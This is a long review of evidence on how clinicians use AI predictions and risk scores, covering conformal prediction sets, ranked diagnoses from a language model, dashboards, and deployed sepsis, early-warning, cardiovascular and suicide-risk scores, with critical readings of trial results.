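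The guarantee also holds only on average across possible groups of reference patients. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the standard guarantee may encourage clinicians to rely on reference groups that are too small, because it holds for groups of any size. With nine reference patients, the resulting cutoff has roughly a one in five chance of covering fewer than 70% of future patients. With 999, actual coverage will almost always fall between 76% and 84%.

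Another weakness of prediction sets for medical decisions is that the cutoff ignores how bad it would be to miss each diagnosis. The first patient's set leaves out pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, because its probability is only 15%, although many doctors would investigate at a much lower probability. This is another hidden threshold of the kind that Birch and colleagues object to. It could be dangerous in practice, since clinicians interviewed in one study that Hullman and colleagues cite described using sets to rule out critical conditions before a risky treatment. A set also does not show which of its diagnoses are more likely. A full list of calibrated probabilities would avoid both problems, but calibrating a probability for every diagnosis can require an impractical amount of data.

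Researchers often evaluate the sets without testing whether they improve decisions. In tests of cancer models, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that when the model's top answer was wrong, the set contained the right one 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the set listed three possibilities that differed in the status of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which showed that another laboratory test was needed. But the 79.7% means little without the size of the sets, because a set of every possible diagnosis would always contain the right one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the classes that several experts had chosen for each image. The sets reliably included the true class, but they often included unlikely ones too.

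### Decisions with a set of answers

The main experiment in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) was a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Participants identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Some had no help, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as those three answers.

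The conformal sets produced higher accuracy than the lists of three in all three tasks. The sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so the participants who used them usually had fewer answers to consider. Participants benefited most when the set contained a single answer. When the researchers changed the method so that the average set for emotions grew from 2.49 to 2.77 answers, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, although they had not planned this comparison. The results support adjusting the length of a list to the model's uncertainty, but they do not support longer lists in general.

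The trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer. In the emotion task, that answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people who copied it would have been more accurate than those who used the sets. The researchers did not tell participants which answer in a set the model ranked highest, so participants could not copy it.

Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets with a single top answer and a fixed-length list in a large online experiment. For easy images, people shown prediction sets were no more accurate than people shown the top answer or the list, and sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage for images unlike those in the model's training data, particularly when the sets were small. This is encouraging for hospitals, where models are often used on unfamiliar kinds of patients,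 but the coverage guarantee does not apply to patients from a different population.

*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant medical experiment. In it, 62 cardiologists received simulated AI advice on ECGs. One group saw a single answer, and the other saw a set of possible answers. The group that saw sets was significantly more accurate. Its advantage was 0.53 standard deviations in complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. Adding a written explanation specific to the case also improved accuracy.

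This is good evidence that showing specialists several diagnoses can be better than showing them one. However, it applies to sets of diagnoses, not to several probabilities or the risks of different outcomes. The researchers also simulated the advice, and how much a set helps depends on how often it contains the right diagnosis when the single answer is wrong.

The benefit of showing a set of answers depends just as much on how well the user can choose among them. Suppose a model's top answer is right 70% of the time and its set contains the right answer 90% of the time. A doctor who picks the right answer from 80% of the sets that contain it is right in 72% of all cases, barely better than copying the top answer. A doctor who picks it from 95% of those sets is right in about 86%. Cardiologists reading ECGs can probably tell the candidate answers apart better than members of the public guessing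 at emotions, which may explain part of the difference between the experiments.

### Ranked diagnoses from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared one diagnosis with a ranked list. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each group diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. The control group had no advice. The other three had advice from GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis, another saw five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, and the third saw a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

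| Advice | How often the advice was right | Average length | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One diagnosis** | 75% | 63 words | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| **Five ranked diagnoses** | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 209 words | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| **Step-by-step argument** | 80% | 189 words | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

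The ranked list did not clearly help radiologists, and its estimated benefit was smaller than that of a single diagnosis. But the comparison is not entirely fair because changing the prompt also changed GPT-4's answers. The single diagnosis was right in 15 of the 20 cases, and the first diagnosis on the list was right in 13. Radiologists who always copied the first answer would have scored 10 percentage points lower with the list, but the actual groups differed by 2.5 points. The other four diagnoses may have partly made up for the less accurate first answer, or the radiologists may have relied partly on their own reading of the scans.

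When the researchers adjusted for decision time and the lengths of the advice and the radiologists' answers, the list group was 4.8 points below the control group. This adjustment is hard to interpret because a list takes longer to read, so adjusting for that time also removes part of the list's effect on readers.

The good result for step-by-step arguments is more surprising, given how little explanations helped against the biased models described earlier. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the scan and may find where it goes wrong. The radiologists given these arguments also received more accurate advice than those given a single diagnosis. Their lead over the list group fell from 9.7 to 3.9 points, and was no longer statistically significant, after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills. The trial is therefore weak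 evidence for any ranking of the formats, but it counts against the assumption that a list of alternatives is bound to help.

### Showing or hiding uncertain predictions

Few tools in use show how reliable their estimate is for a particular patient. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 papers on tools that clinicians were using or could obtain. The output included a number in 96. The review counted 90 that expressed uncertainty in some way, but 68 of them did so only with a single probability, such as a 70% risk, which does not show how reliable that estimate is.

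One response to an uncertain prediction is to withhold it. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed and treated hypothetical patients who could have several conditions at once. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all of an AI's predictions or only its predictions for some conditions. Hiding predictions reduced the harm that inaccurate ones did to overall accuracy.

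It also changed the balance between false positives and false negatives, which may not show up in average accuracy. Suppose a tool reports a high probability of pneumonia but leaves heart failure blank because its estimate is too uncertain. One doctor may investigate heart failure more carefully, while another may take the blank as reassurance. Doctors will order more unnecessary tests if the first reaction is more common, and miss more cases if the second is. A display showing "uncertain: 20% to 70%" gives more information than a blank, but the experiment did not compare the two.

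The trial of traffic-light ratings described earlier suggests that clinicians can use a separate signal of reliability. But the ratings were about the quality of written advice, and a 95% interval around a risk might not have the same effect. An interval is also harder to act on than a red light, because the clinician has to work out whether any value inside it would change the decision.

### Dashboards for transplant, kidney and maternity patients

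Hospital dashboards often combine a risk score with its history, its inputs and a written comment. If clinicians do better with such a dashboard, it is difficult to tell which part helped.

In *When Performance is not Enough*, Roller, Budde and colleagues (2022) built a dashboard for kidney transplant patients. It showed the predicted risk of a serious infection within 90 days, how that risk had changed over time, a traffic-light category, and the factors that most influenced the prediction. Four junior and four senior doctors estimated patients' risks, first from the records alone and later from the records and the dashboard. The study included 120 patients, 38 of whom developed an infection.

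| | AUROC without the dashboard | AUROC with the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Senior doctors | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| All doctors | 0.630 | 0.622 |

The model alone had an AUROC of 0.719. It ranked patients better than the doctors did, but the doctors as a group did not benefit from using it. They also became less likely to call a patient high-risk. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of infection, the doctors identified 45% of the infections without the dashboard and 37% with it, while the share of infection-free patients they classified correctly rose from 69% to 83%. A doctor who worries most about missing an infection might prefer the results without the dashboard.

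Four doctors in each group are too few to conclude from the opposite changes among juniors and seniors that inexperienced doctors gain guidance while experienced ones lose confidence in sound judgements. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, found the opposite pattern. It tested a dashboard called AICare with 16 clinicians in Chinese kidney and maternity departments. Each clinician assessed five patients with the dashboard and five with an ordinary summary of the record. Among the eight clinicians whose accuracy the researchers could compare, the five seniors improved from 56% to 80% with the dashboard and the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, and chance is the most likely explanation for the contradiction between the studies.

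AICare plots a patient's risk over successive visits, lists the factors behind it, adds a summary by a language model, and compares the patient with others. Clinicians gave the risk trend the highest average rating for usefulness, 83 out of 100. One nurse called it "far more valuable than a single score". The preference makes clinical sense, because a patient whose risk has risen from 10% to 30% in two months may well need different care from one who has been at 30% for years. But several clinicians found the same chart messy or overwhelming when it also displayed blood results and other indicators. One suggested making the main risk curve more prominent.

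Clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare. Their overall accuracy was 72.5% with it and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Zhu and colleagues, p = 0.62). If their decisions did not improve, the added confidence could make errors harder to correct. Neither this study nor the transplant study included a group that saw the risk score alone, so neither shows that adding the other panels helped.

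Intensive care doctors already face more data than they can read. In 2011 Ahmed and colleagues published a randomised crossover trial in which 20 intensive care doctors reviewed the records of patients who were said to be bleeding. The doctors used either the standard electronic record or an integrated display that grouped the most important information by body system. The integrated display contained a median of about 100 data points per patient and the standard record about 1,000. Doctors worked faster with the integrated display, reported less effort, and made a median of 0.5 errors instead of 2.

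The better display in the trial worked by selecting and organising information. It left out about nine-tenths of the data but kept several dimensions visible without merging them into a score. This is encouraging for critics of single scores, but it also suggests that adding panels does not always improve a display.

### When more information makes decisions worse

Details about how a model works can distract people from its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The models made the same predictions, but only some participants could see how the model calculated them. Those participants were less able to notice and correct large errors, such as when the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment. The researchers thought that information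 overload was the likely reason. The result bears more directly on explanations than on multidimensional outputs, because participants saw a model's internal weights rather than a second risk or a competing diagnosis. But it does show that accurate, relevant information can make people worse at catching a model's errors, even when designers hoped it would help.

Extra information can also take time that clinicians don't have. In the skin lesion experiment, raters spent more than three times as long on the similar images as on the seven probabilities, but the images didn't improve their accuracy, and they looked at fewer images as the test went on. The time needed depends on how much work a display requires, not just on how many items it contains. Raters could read seven bars on a chart at a glance, but they had to compare the similar images with the patient's lesion one at a time. Cresswell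 and colleagues found no consistent difference in speed between people with prediction sets and people without help.

A third danger is that a list gives people more ways to confirm what they already think. In the skin lesion experiment, raters who disagreed with the top answer typically kept their own diagnosis only if the network had ranked it second or third. This may have been sensible, particularly when the probabilities were close, and raters were more willing to switch when the gap was large. But people searching the list for support would behave the same way. Hullman and colleagues report that some participants in the image-labelling experiment chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the prediction set.

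That check should reassure a doctor less when the set is larger. Suppose she is 50% sure of her diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis appears in the set 95% of the time. If a wrong diagnosis appears 20% of the time, seeing hers in the set should raise her confidence to about 83%. If the sets are larger and a wrong diagnosis appears 50% of the time, her confidence should rise only to about 66%. A doctor who treats presence in the set as confirmation in both cases will be overconfident with the larger one. None of these experiments measured how often selective reading led to a wrong decision, so its importance in clinics is unknown.

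### A test of the number of quantities

To isolate the effect of the number of quantities shown, an experiment would have to hold the amount of information constant. Adding a second risk to a display usually changes the amount of information too. The earlier anticoagulant decision shows how researchers could separate the two. The two hypothetical patients had the same risk of stroke but different risks of bleeding. With a bleed counting double, the drug gave the first patient a net gain of 1.6 points and the second a net loss of 2.4.

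Suppose the two kinds of patient are equally common and all the doctors know the drug's effects and the patient's view of bleeding. Three displays based on the same model would then allow the following results:

| Display | Quantities shown | Best possible average gain per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke risk | 1 | 0, by treating nobody |
| Stroke risk and bleeding risk | 2 | 0.8 points, by treating only the first kind of patient |
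| Net gain from the drug | 1 | 0.8 points, by treating only the first kind of patient |

A doctor who sees only the stroke risk cannot tell the patients apart, and treating everyone would produce an average loss of 0.4 points. Comparing this display with the second, which shows both risks, would measure how much the missing information improves decisions. The third display, which shows the net gain, supports decisions as good as the second does, so comparing those two would measure how much doctors lose by having to combine the risks themselves. If doctors achieved 0.5 points with the two risks and 0.7 with the net gain, both sides would be right, since stroke risk alone would be inadequate, as the critics say, and people would combine risks badly, as the defenders of single numbers say.

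The third display is a problem because a positive net gain comes close to an instruction to prescribe. To separate the effect of directing the decision from the effect of the number of quantities, researchers could add an explicit recommendation to each display for half of the doctors. They would also need a group with no aid and a fourth display with both risks and the net gain, which is what critics recommend in the weaker version of their claim.

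Some of the predictions should be wrong in the same way on every display. Researchers could falsify the stroke risk, which all three displays use, in cases where the patient's record contains evidence against the false figure. Participants who followed that figure would then be showing automation bias rather than reasonable trust. Researchers should report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions, then combine them, weighted by an error rate typical of real tools.

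These experiments should measure how good each decision was given what the doctor could have known. Hullman and colleagues object to the usual practice of scoring people on whether they turned out to be right. A doctor who tests for melanoma when it is the most likely diagnosis has made a good decision, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Counting correct answers also treats a missed melanoma and an unnecessary test as equally serious. Scoring each choice by its expected gain under the patient's stated values avoids both problems.

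UCSF's planned trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, will give about 100 clinicians eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness, each with five possible diagnoses. The trial varies whether the AI's probabilities come with 95% intervals and whether the software combines those probabilities with the clinician's own initial estimate, which is one way to adjust a score for what the clinician already knows. Half the predictions in every condition will be deliberately misleading. The registry lists the trial as not yet open to participants.

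The trial's main analysis concerns diagnostic accuracy, although clinicians will also choose tests and treatments. If everyone completes all eight cases, clinicians will make about 100 assessments with misleading predictions on each of the four displays. The researchers calculated the sample size to detect the overall effects of the two features, so the trial may be too small to show whether intervals help specifically when the AI is wrong. Every participant will see probabilities for the same five diagnoses, so the trial will not compare showing one diagnosis with showing several.

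## What happens when scores are used in care

Trials with written cases measure only the clinician's answer. In a real clinic, a score helps a patient only if someone sees it, acts differently because of it, and that action works. A score can fail because the model predicts badly, because no useful action follows from the prediction, or because staff misread the output or can't use it in the form they receive. Only the last of these problems bears directly on how many quantities an output should show.

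### Cardiovascular risk scores

*Risk scoring for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Karmali et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 41 randomised trials with about 194,000 participants. The trials compared usual care with giving doctors or patients a risk score, such as a ten-year percentage.

| | With a risk score | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Started or stepped up cholesterol drugs | 15.7% | 10.7% |
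| Started or stepped up blood pressure drugs | 17.2% | 11.4% |
| Had a cardiovascular event | 5.4% | 5.3% |

The scores led to more prescribing and slightly lowered average systolic blood pressure, by 2.8 mm Hg, and total cholesterol, by 0.1 mmol/L. But cardiovascular events were about equally common in both groups (relative risk 1.01, 95% interval 0.95 to 1.08). Only three trials, with 99,070 participants, contributed data on events, and Karmali and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality.

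The change in prescribing may have been too small to produce a measurable drop in heart attacks and strokes. About five more people in every 100 started or stepped up a cholesterol drug. If each of them had a 10% risk and the drug cut it by a quarter, the extra treatment would prevent one event for every 800 people in the trial. The event rate would fall from 5.3% to just under 5.2%, a difference far too small for these trials to rule out.

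Statins work, and cardiovascular models rank patients reasonably well, so the weak point seems to be the step from score to prescription. Bonner and colleagues (2013) interviewed 25 family doctors in New South Wales for *General practitioners' use of different cardiovascular risk assessment strategies*. Some relied on the calculated risk, and some adjusted it for factors such as family history. Others trusted their own judgement, or did not calculate the risk because they lacked time or thought the calculation unsuitable for the patient.

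Some trials of risk scores also include counselling or training, which makes it hard to tell what effect the score itself had. The review *Impact of provision of cardiovascular disease risk estimates to healthcare professionals* therefore included only studies in which the estimate was the sole difference between the groups. This isolates the effect of showing a risk estimate, but not the effect of adding a second one.

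### Early warning scores on hospital wards

Hospitals across the NHS use NEWS2, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review and a total of 7 triggers an emergency response. A single reading that earns 3 points, such as 25 or more breaths a minute, also triggers a review, even if everything else is normal. The rule uses individual scores as well as the total because a patient with one very abnormal reading can still have a low total.

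A score that warns of deterioration is useful only if someone comes to the bedside. Early randomised trials of automatic alerts for deteriorating ward patients found no significant difference in outcomes. Two later systems had better results.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) studied a model that Kaiser Permanente introduced in stages at 19 Californian hospitals. Nurses working remotely reviewed each alert and the patient's record, then phoned a rapid-response nurse at the hospital if they were concerned. Ward staff did not receive the alerts directly. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running than where it was not. The hospitals were not randomised, and the study did not test the alerts without the remote nurses.

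In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to usual care or to a system called CONCERN, which looks for patterns in nurses' record-keeping. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to take extra measurements and write more comments, often before the vital signs become clearly abnormal. CONCERN turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red warning that the whole team can see. Among 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower with the system, while unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common. The extra transfers suggest that staff acted on the warnings, but an effect on mortality this large needs to be replicated elsewhere.

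### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, needs early treatment but is hard to catch because it has no single definitive test. Epic Systems, whose record software is common in American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. It produced a score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had properly checked it.

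Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 7% of which involved sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they report an AUROC of 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert set at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
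| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it. Doctors had already given timely treatment to most of the patients it correctly flagged. Just 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient whom a prompt response might have helped.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's own figures were higher. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

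The model failed mainly because it predicted poorly. A display with intervals and competing diagnoses would still have missed most of the cases if it relied on the same model. Results at other hospitals were mixed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the model and reports an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

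Even this model may have helped in one hospital, where a small randomised project in the emergency department sent its alerts to both the treating clinicians and the pharmacists. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) summarises the project and reports that patients in the alert group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. A mediocre model can be useful if it prompts someone to prepare antibiotics sooner, although nobody has shown that this result holds elsewhere.

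### Sepsis alerts that may have saved lives

Boussina and colleagues' own study concerns COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis in two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER uses conformal prediction, described earlier as a method for making shortlists, to detect patients whose data are too unlike the data it was trained on. It labels these cases "indeterminate" and does not raise an alert. The developers had previously reported that this cut false alarms by 75%.

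Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and decided whether to involve a doctor. They closed only 5.9% of the alerts without responding, and for over half they chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". Those patients received antibiotics sooner than patients whose nurses did not suspect an infection, but this is weak evidence for the alert because nurses presumably called the doctor about the clearest cases.

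The researchers compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the alert went live with 1,152 from afterwards. Mortality was 9.5% with the alert, and their statistical model estimated that it would have been 11.4% without it. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to about 22 fewer deaths in five months. Hospitals also completed the recommended set of early treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%.

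More than half of that reduction in mortality depends on the estimate of what mortality would have been without the alert. Actual mortality before the alert was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. It is plausible that mortality would otherwise have risen, since the period with the alert ran from December to April, but the study had no hospital without the alert over the same months to confirm this. The fall in mortality was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

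They cite similar findings for a system called TREWS, where mortality was lower among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert. That study was not randomised either, and a patient whose doctor responds quickly to an alert may also be getting better care in other ways. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the COMPOSER study, notes that few medical AI models reach randomised trials and fewer still show a meaningful benefit in them.

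The largest randomised test, the SCREEN trial, used a much simpler score. Arabi and colleagues automated qSOFA, the three-item score described earlier, on wards in five Saudi hospitals. The trial included 60,055 patients and had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward started without visible alerts and switched them on at a randomly chosen time. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a score of 2 or more sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who had training in how to respond and were expected to acknowledge the alert and document what they did.

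Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, gives these results:

| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours of an alert | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Death in hospital within 90 days, all patients | 3.2% | 3.1% |

The unadjusted death rates were almost identical, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment matters because wards switched the alerts on over time, so patients with visible alerts mostly came later, when COVID-19 was more common. About 12% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems.

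Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that hospitals should not change their practice because of a tiny benefit that appears only after adjustment. Some adjustment was unavoidable, because a raw comparison in this design confuses the effect of the alert with changes over time. But the result then depends on how well the statistical model separates the two during a pandemic, so it is much less certain than the result of a trial this size would normally be. Patients with visible alerts also had more cardiac arrest calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. Extra treatment may have caused some of these harms.

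Results in England are also mixed. *Digital innovation in healthcare* covers 718,000 patients in four NHS trusts between 2010 and 2020. Three of the trusts introduced sepsis screening tools, each with its own algorithm, and one of the tools was on paper. After adjustment for existing trends, mortality fell significantly in two of the three trusts.

### Sepsis models in 2025 and 2026

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It no longer has the main design faults of the first, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

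*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The table shows its performance when each site sets the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
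|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The same score can mean very different things in different hospitals. A patient with a score of 30 would be well above the threshold in Michigan and below it at Emory. A doctor who moves between the two cannot interpret a 30 the same way in both places, and nothing in the displayed score shows this.

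The table also shows that better discrimination does not guarantee more useful alerts. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis in Oregon, where sepsis was about three and a half times as common.

False alarms remain a serious burden. Sites would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the total but not make any single alert more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that researchers often judge such models by each patient's results over a whole hospital stay. Staff have to respond to individual alerts as they arrive, and the new Epic model looks weaker by that measure. Its AUROC for sepsis within four hours was 0.75 to 0.86 across the four sites.

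Epic also advises against relying on the model in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, this restriction ruled out 30% of the patients who developed sepsis. The new version predicts sepsis much better than the one that failed in 2021, but Wong and colleagues did not study whether it saves lives, and its effect on patients is still unknown.

### Suicide risk scales and false reassurance

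Staff who see people after self-harm have often used questionnaires that give a total score or sort people into low, medium and high risk. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the NHS, tells professionals in its 2022 guideline *Self-harm* not to use risk scales or these risk categories to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or discharged.

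An example with made-up but realistic figures shows why a low score is dangerous. Suppose that 10,000 people come to hospital after harming themselves, and that 50 of them (0.5%) die by suicide within a year. A scale correctly labels 80% of the people who don't die by suicide as low-risk. It labels 30 of the 50 who do (60%) as high-risk, but it labels the other 20 as low-risk.

| | Die by suicide | Do not | Total | Risk of suicide |
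|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 30 | 1,990 | 2,020 | 1.5% |
| Low score | 20 | 7,960 | 7,980 | 0.25% |
| Everyone | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

Of the people with a low score, 99.75% do not die by suicide. The figure for everyone assessed is 99.5%, so the scale adds very little. Of the 50 deaths, 20 are among people labelled low-risk, and more than 98% of people with a high score do not die by suicide.

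The consequences are worst when scores are used to decide who gets help. Suppose good follow-up care prevents one suicide in five. Offering it to everyone would prevent ten deaths, but offering it only to people with high scores would prevent six, leaving four preventable deaths among people with low scores.

Low scores are also unreliable for more common outcomes. If 20% of the 10,000 people harm themselves again, and the scale is equally accurate for repeat self-harm, 800 of the 7,200 people with low scores (one in nine) will do so. Most clinicians would not call that a low risk.

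NICE recommends that staff assess the needs of each person who has self-harmed and work out with them how to keep them safe. This resembles what critics of single scores want, because it replaces a total with several facts about the person, such as what led to the self-harm and what support they have at home. But NICE objects to prediction itself. Separate scores for suicide, self-harm and relapse would not resolve this objection, since each would have the same weakness. Even an accurate "high risk" label would not show whether someone needs help with debt, alcohol or an abusive partner.

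### How clinicians use a score

Trials usually report whether care changed, but rarely how staff interpreted the score. In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) studied this at three American hospitals that implant mechanical heart pumps. The pumps can extend the lives of people with severe heart failure, but many patients die soon after the operation. The researchers designed software that prepares slides for the weekly meeting where staff discuss candidates for the implant. A small chart in the corner showed the patient's predicted survival after the operation and the most likely causes of death. The researchers intended staff to pass over the chart when it matched their opinion and slow down when it did not.

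The three hospitals would not allow predictions for real patients, so the researchers used invented cases. They presented these cases at meetings in two of the hospitals and interviewed 17 staff members across all three. The study therefore shows how clinicians interpret a prediction, but not whether it would change a decision about a real patient.

Staff had ignored or abandoned most of the tools they already had. One hospital showed predictions from a nationally validated model at its meetings for a year, with a nurse practitioner typing in each patient's data. The hospital stopped after two journal articles reported that the model was badly calibrated. Nobody used the four other models in its record system, because they also required manual data entry. At another hospital, doctors who did research on risk models made little use of them for their own patients.

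In a study by Yang and colleagues, clinicians who looked at the same survival chart drew opposite conclusions. One took it to mean that a pump would be futile, and another that the team should operate before the patient got worse. Both had reduced the curve to a yes or no on surgery. Others thought the chart meaningless because every candidate's would look much the same. People may read an ambiguous chart as support for a decision they have already made, although the researchers did not record what each clinician thought beforehand. Senior doctors also decided which patients and which facts the meeting discussed, so they could cite figures that supported their view and omit others.

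Junior staff, including nurse practitioners and coordinators, often doubted that senior doctors listened to them, and they hoped a slide would carry more weight than their own opinion. One wanted something visible so that she could say, "Let's slow down a bit here." Many worried more about a patient's quality of life after surgery than about how long the patient would survive. A chart of survival alone would not have helped them make that point, and might have strengthened the case for operating. This is some of the best field evidence for showing a second outcome, because the staff disagreed about which outcome mattered most and the chart displayed only one.

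The wording of the output also caused confusion. The chart for one patient gave a life expectancy of 21 days if the team implanted the pump "now". Clinicians were unsure what "now" meant, since they rarely operate on the day of the meeting, and one asked whether they could just wait. Staff also wanted to know which risk factors they could change. Many assumed that any factor that predicted a bad outcome also caused it, so a longer list could have led them to treat the wrong thing.

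Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, asked clinicians why they had stopped using the sepsis prediction module in their record system. The researchers concluded that the module focused on the final decision, while clinicians wanted help with earlier steps, such as forming hypotheses and choosing tests. The researchers then built SepsisLab, a prototype that shows how a patient's risk may change over the next few hours, how uncertain the forecast is, and which laboratory tests would reduce that uncertainty. Six clinicians evaluated it and responded well, but nobody has compared it with a plain score in patient care.

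### Why scores fail

One can separate the causes of failure by asking what would have fixed the problem. If a more accurate model would have helped with the same screen and protocol, the problem was the model. If even a perfect prediction would have changed nothing, staff lacked a useful action to take. If displaying the same prediction differently would have helped, the problem was the form of the output.

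| Cause | Clearest case | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor model** | Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan | Better training data and a better definition of sepsis |
| **No useful action attached** | A "high risk" label after self-harm | An assessment of what the person needs |
| **Poor form of output** | The survival chart for heart pumps | A clear time frame, and quality of life as well as survival |

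Many failures have more than one cause. Suicide scales predict poorly and give staff little guidance on what to do. Effective treatment is available for cardiovascular risk, but trials of cardiovascular scores changed prescribing only modestly, much like Kappen's first trial of nausea predictions. A firmer link to treatment or a clearer display might have helped, but the trials did not test either.

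None of these deployments shows that patients did worse because the algorithm produced one number instead of several. The heart-pump study comes closest, but it used hypothetical cases and did not measure patient outcomes. The clinicians who abandoned the sepsis module disliked its form, but they may also have been right to distrust its predictions.

The successes are just as hard to attribute to an algorithm's output, because other changes were made at the same time. COMPOSER was introduced with nurses who screened the alerts, Kaiser's model with a remote team, and SCREEN with training and required responses. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes a Baton Rouge hospital that followed its sepsis alerts with a blood test that sorts patients into three bands, and wrote a treatment pathway for each band. Paper-based screening is also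 hard to evaluate on its own. Of the 17 studies in *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, 11 introduced screening together with another change, usually a new treatment protocol.

Most of these systems gave staff a single alert, so a deployment can evidently do well without multiple outputs. But an alert on a ward only has to get someone to look at the patient, and the nurse or doctor who arrives can then gather the information it left out. A hospital that installs a similar model without staff to respond to its alerts can't assume it will get the same results.
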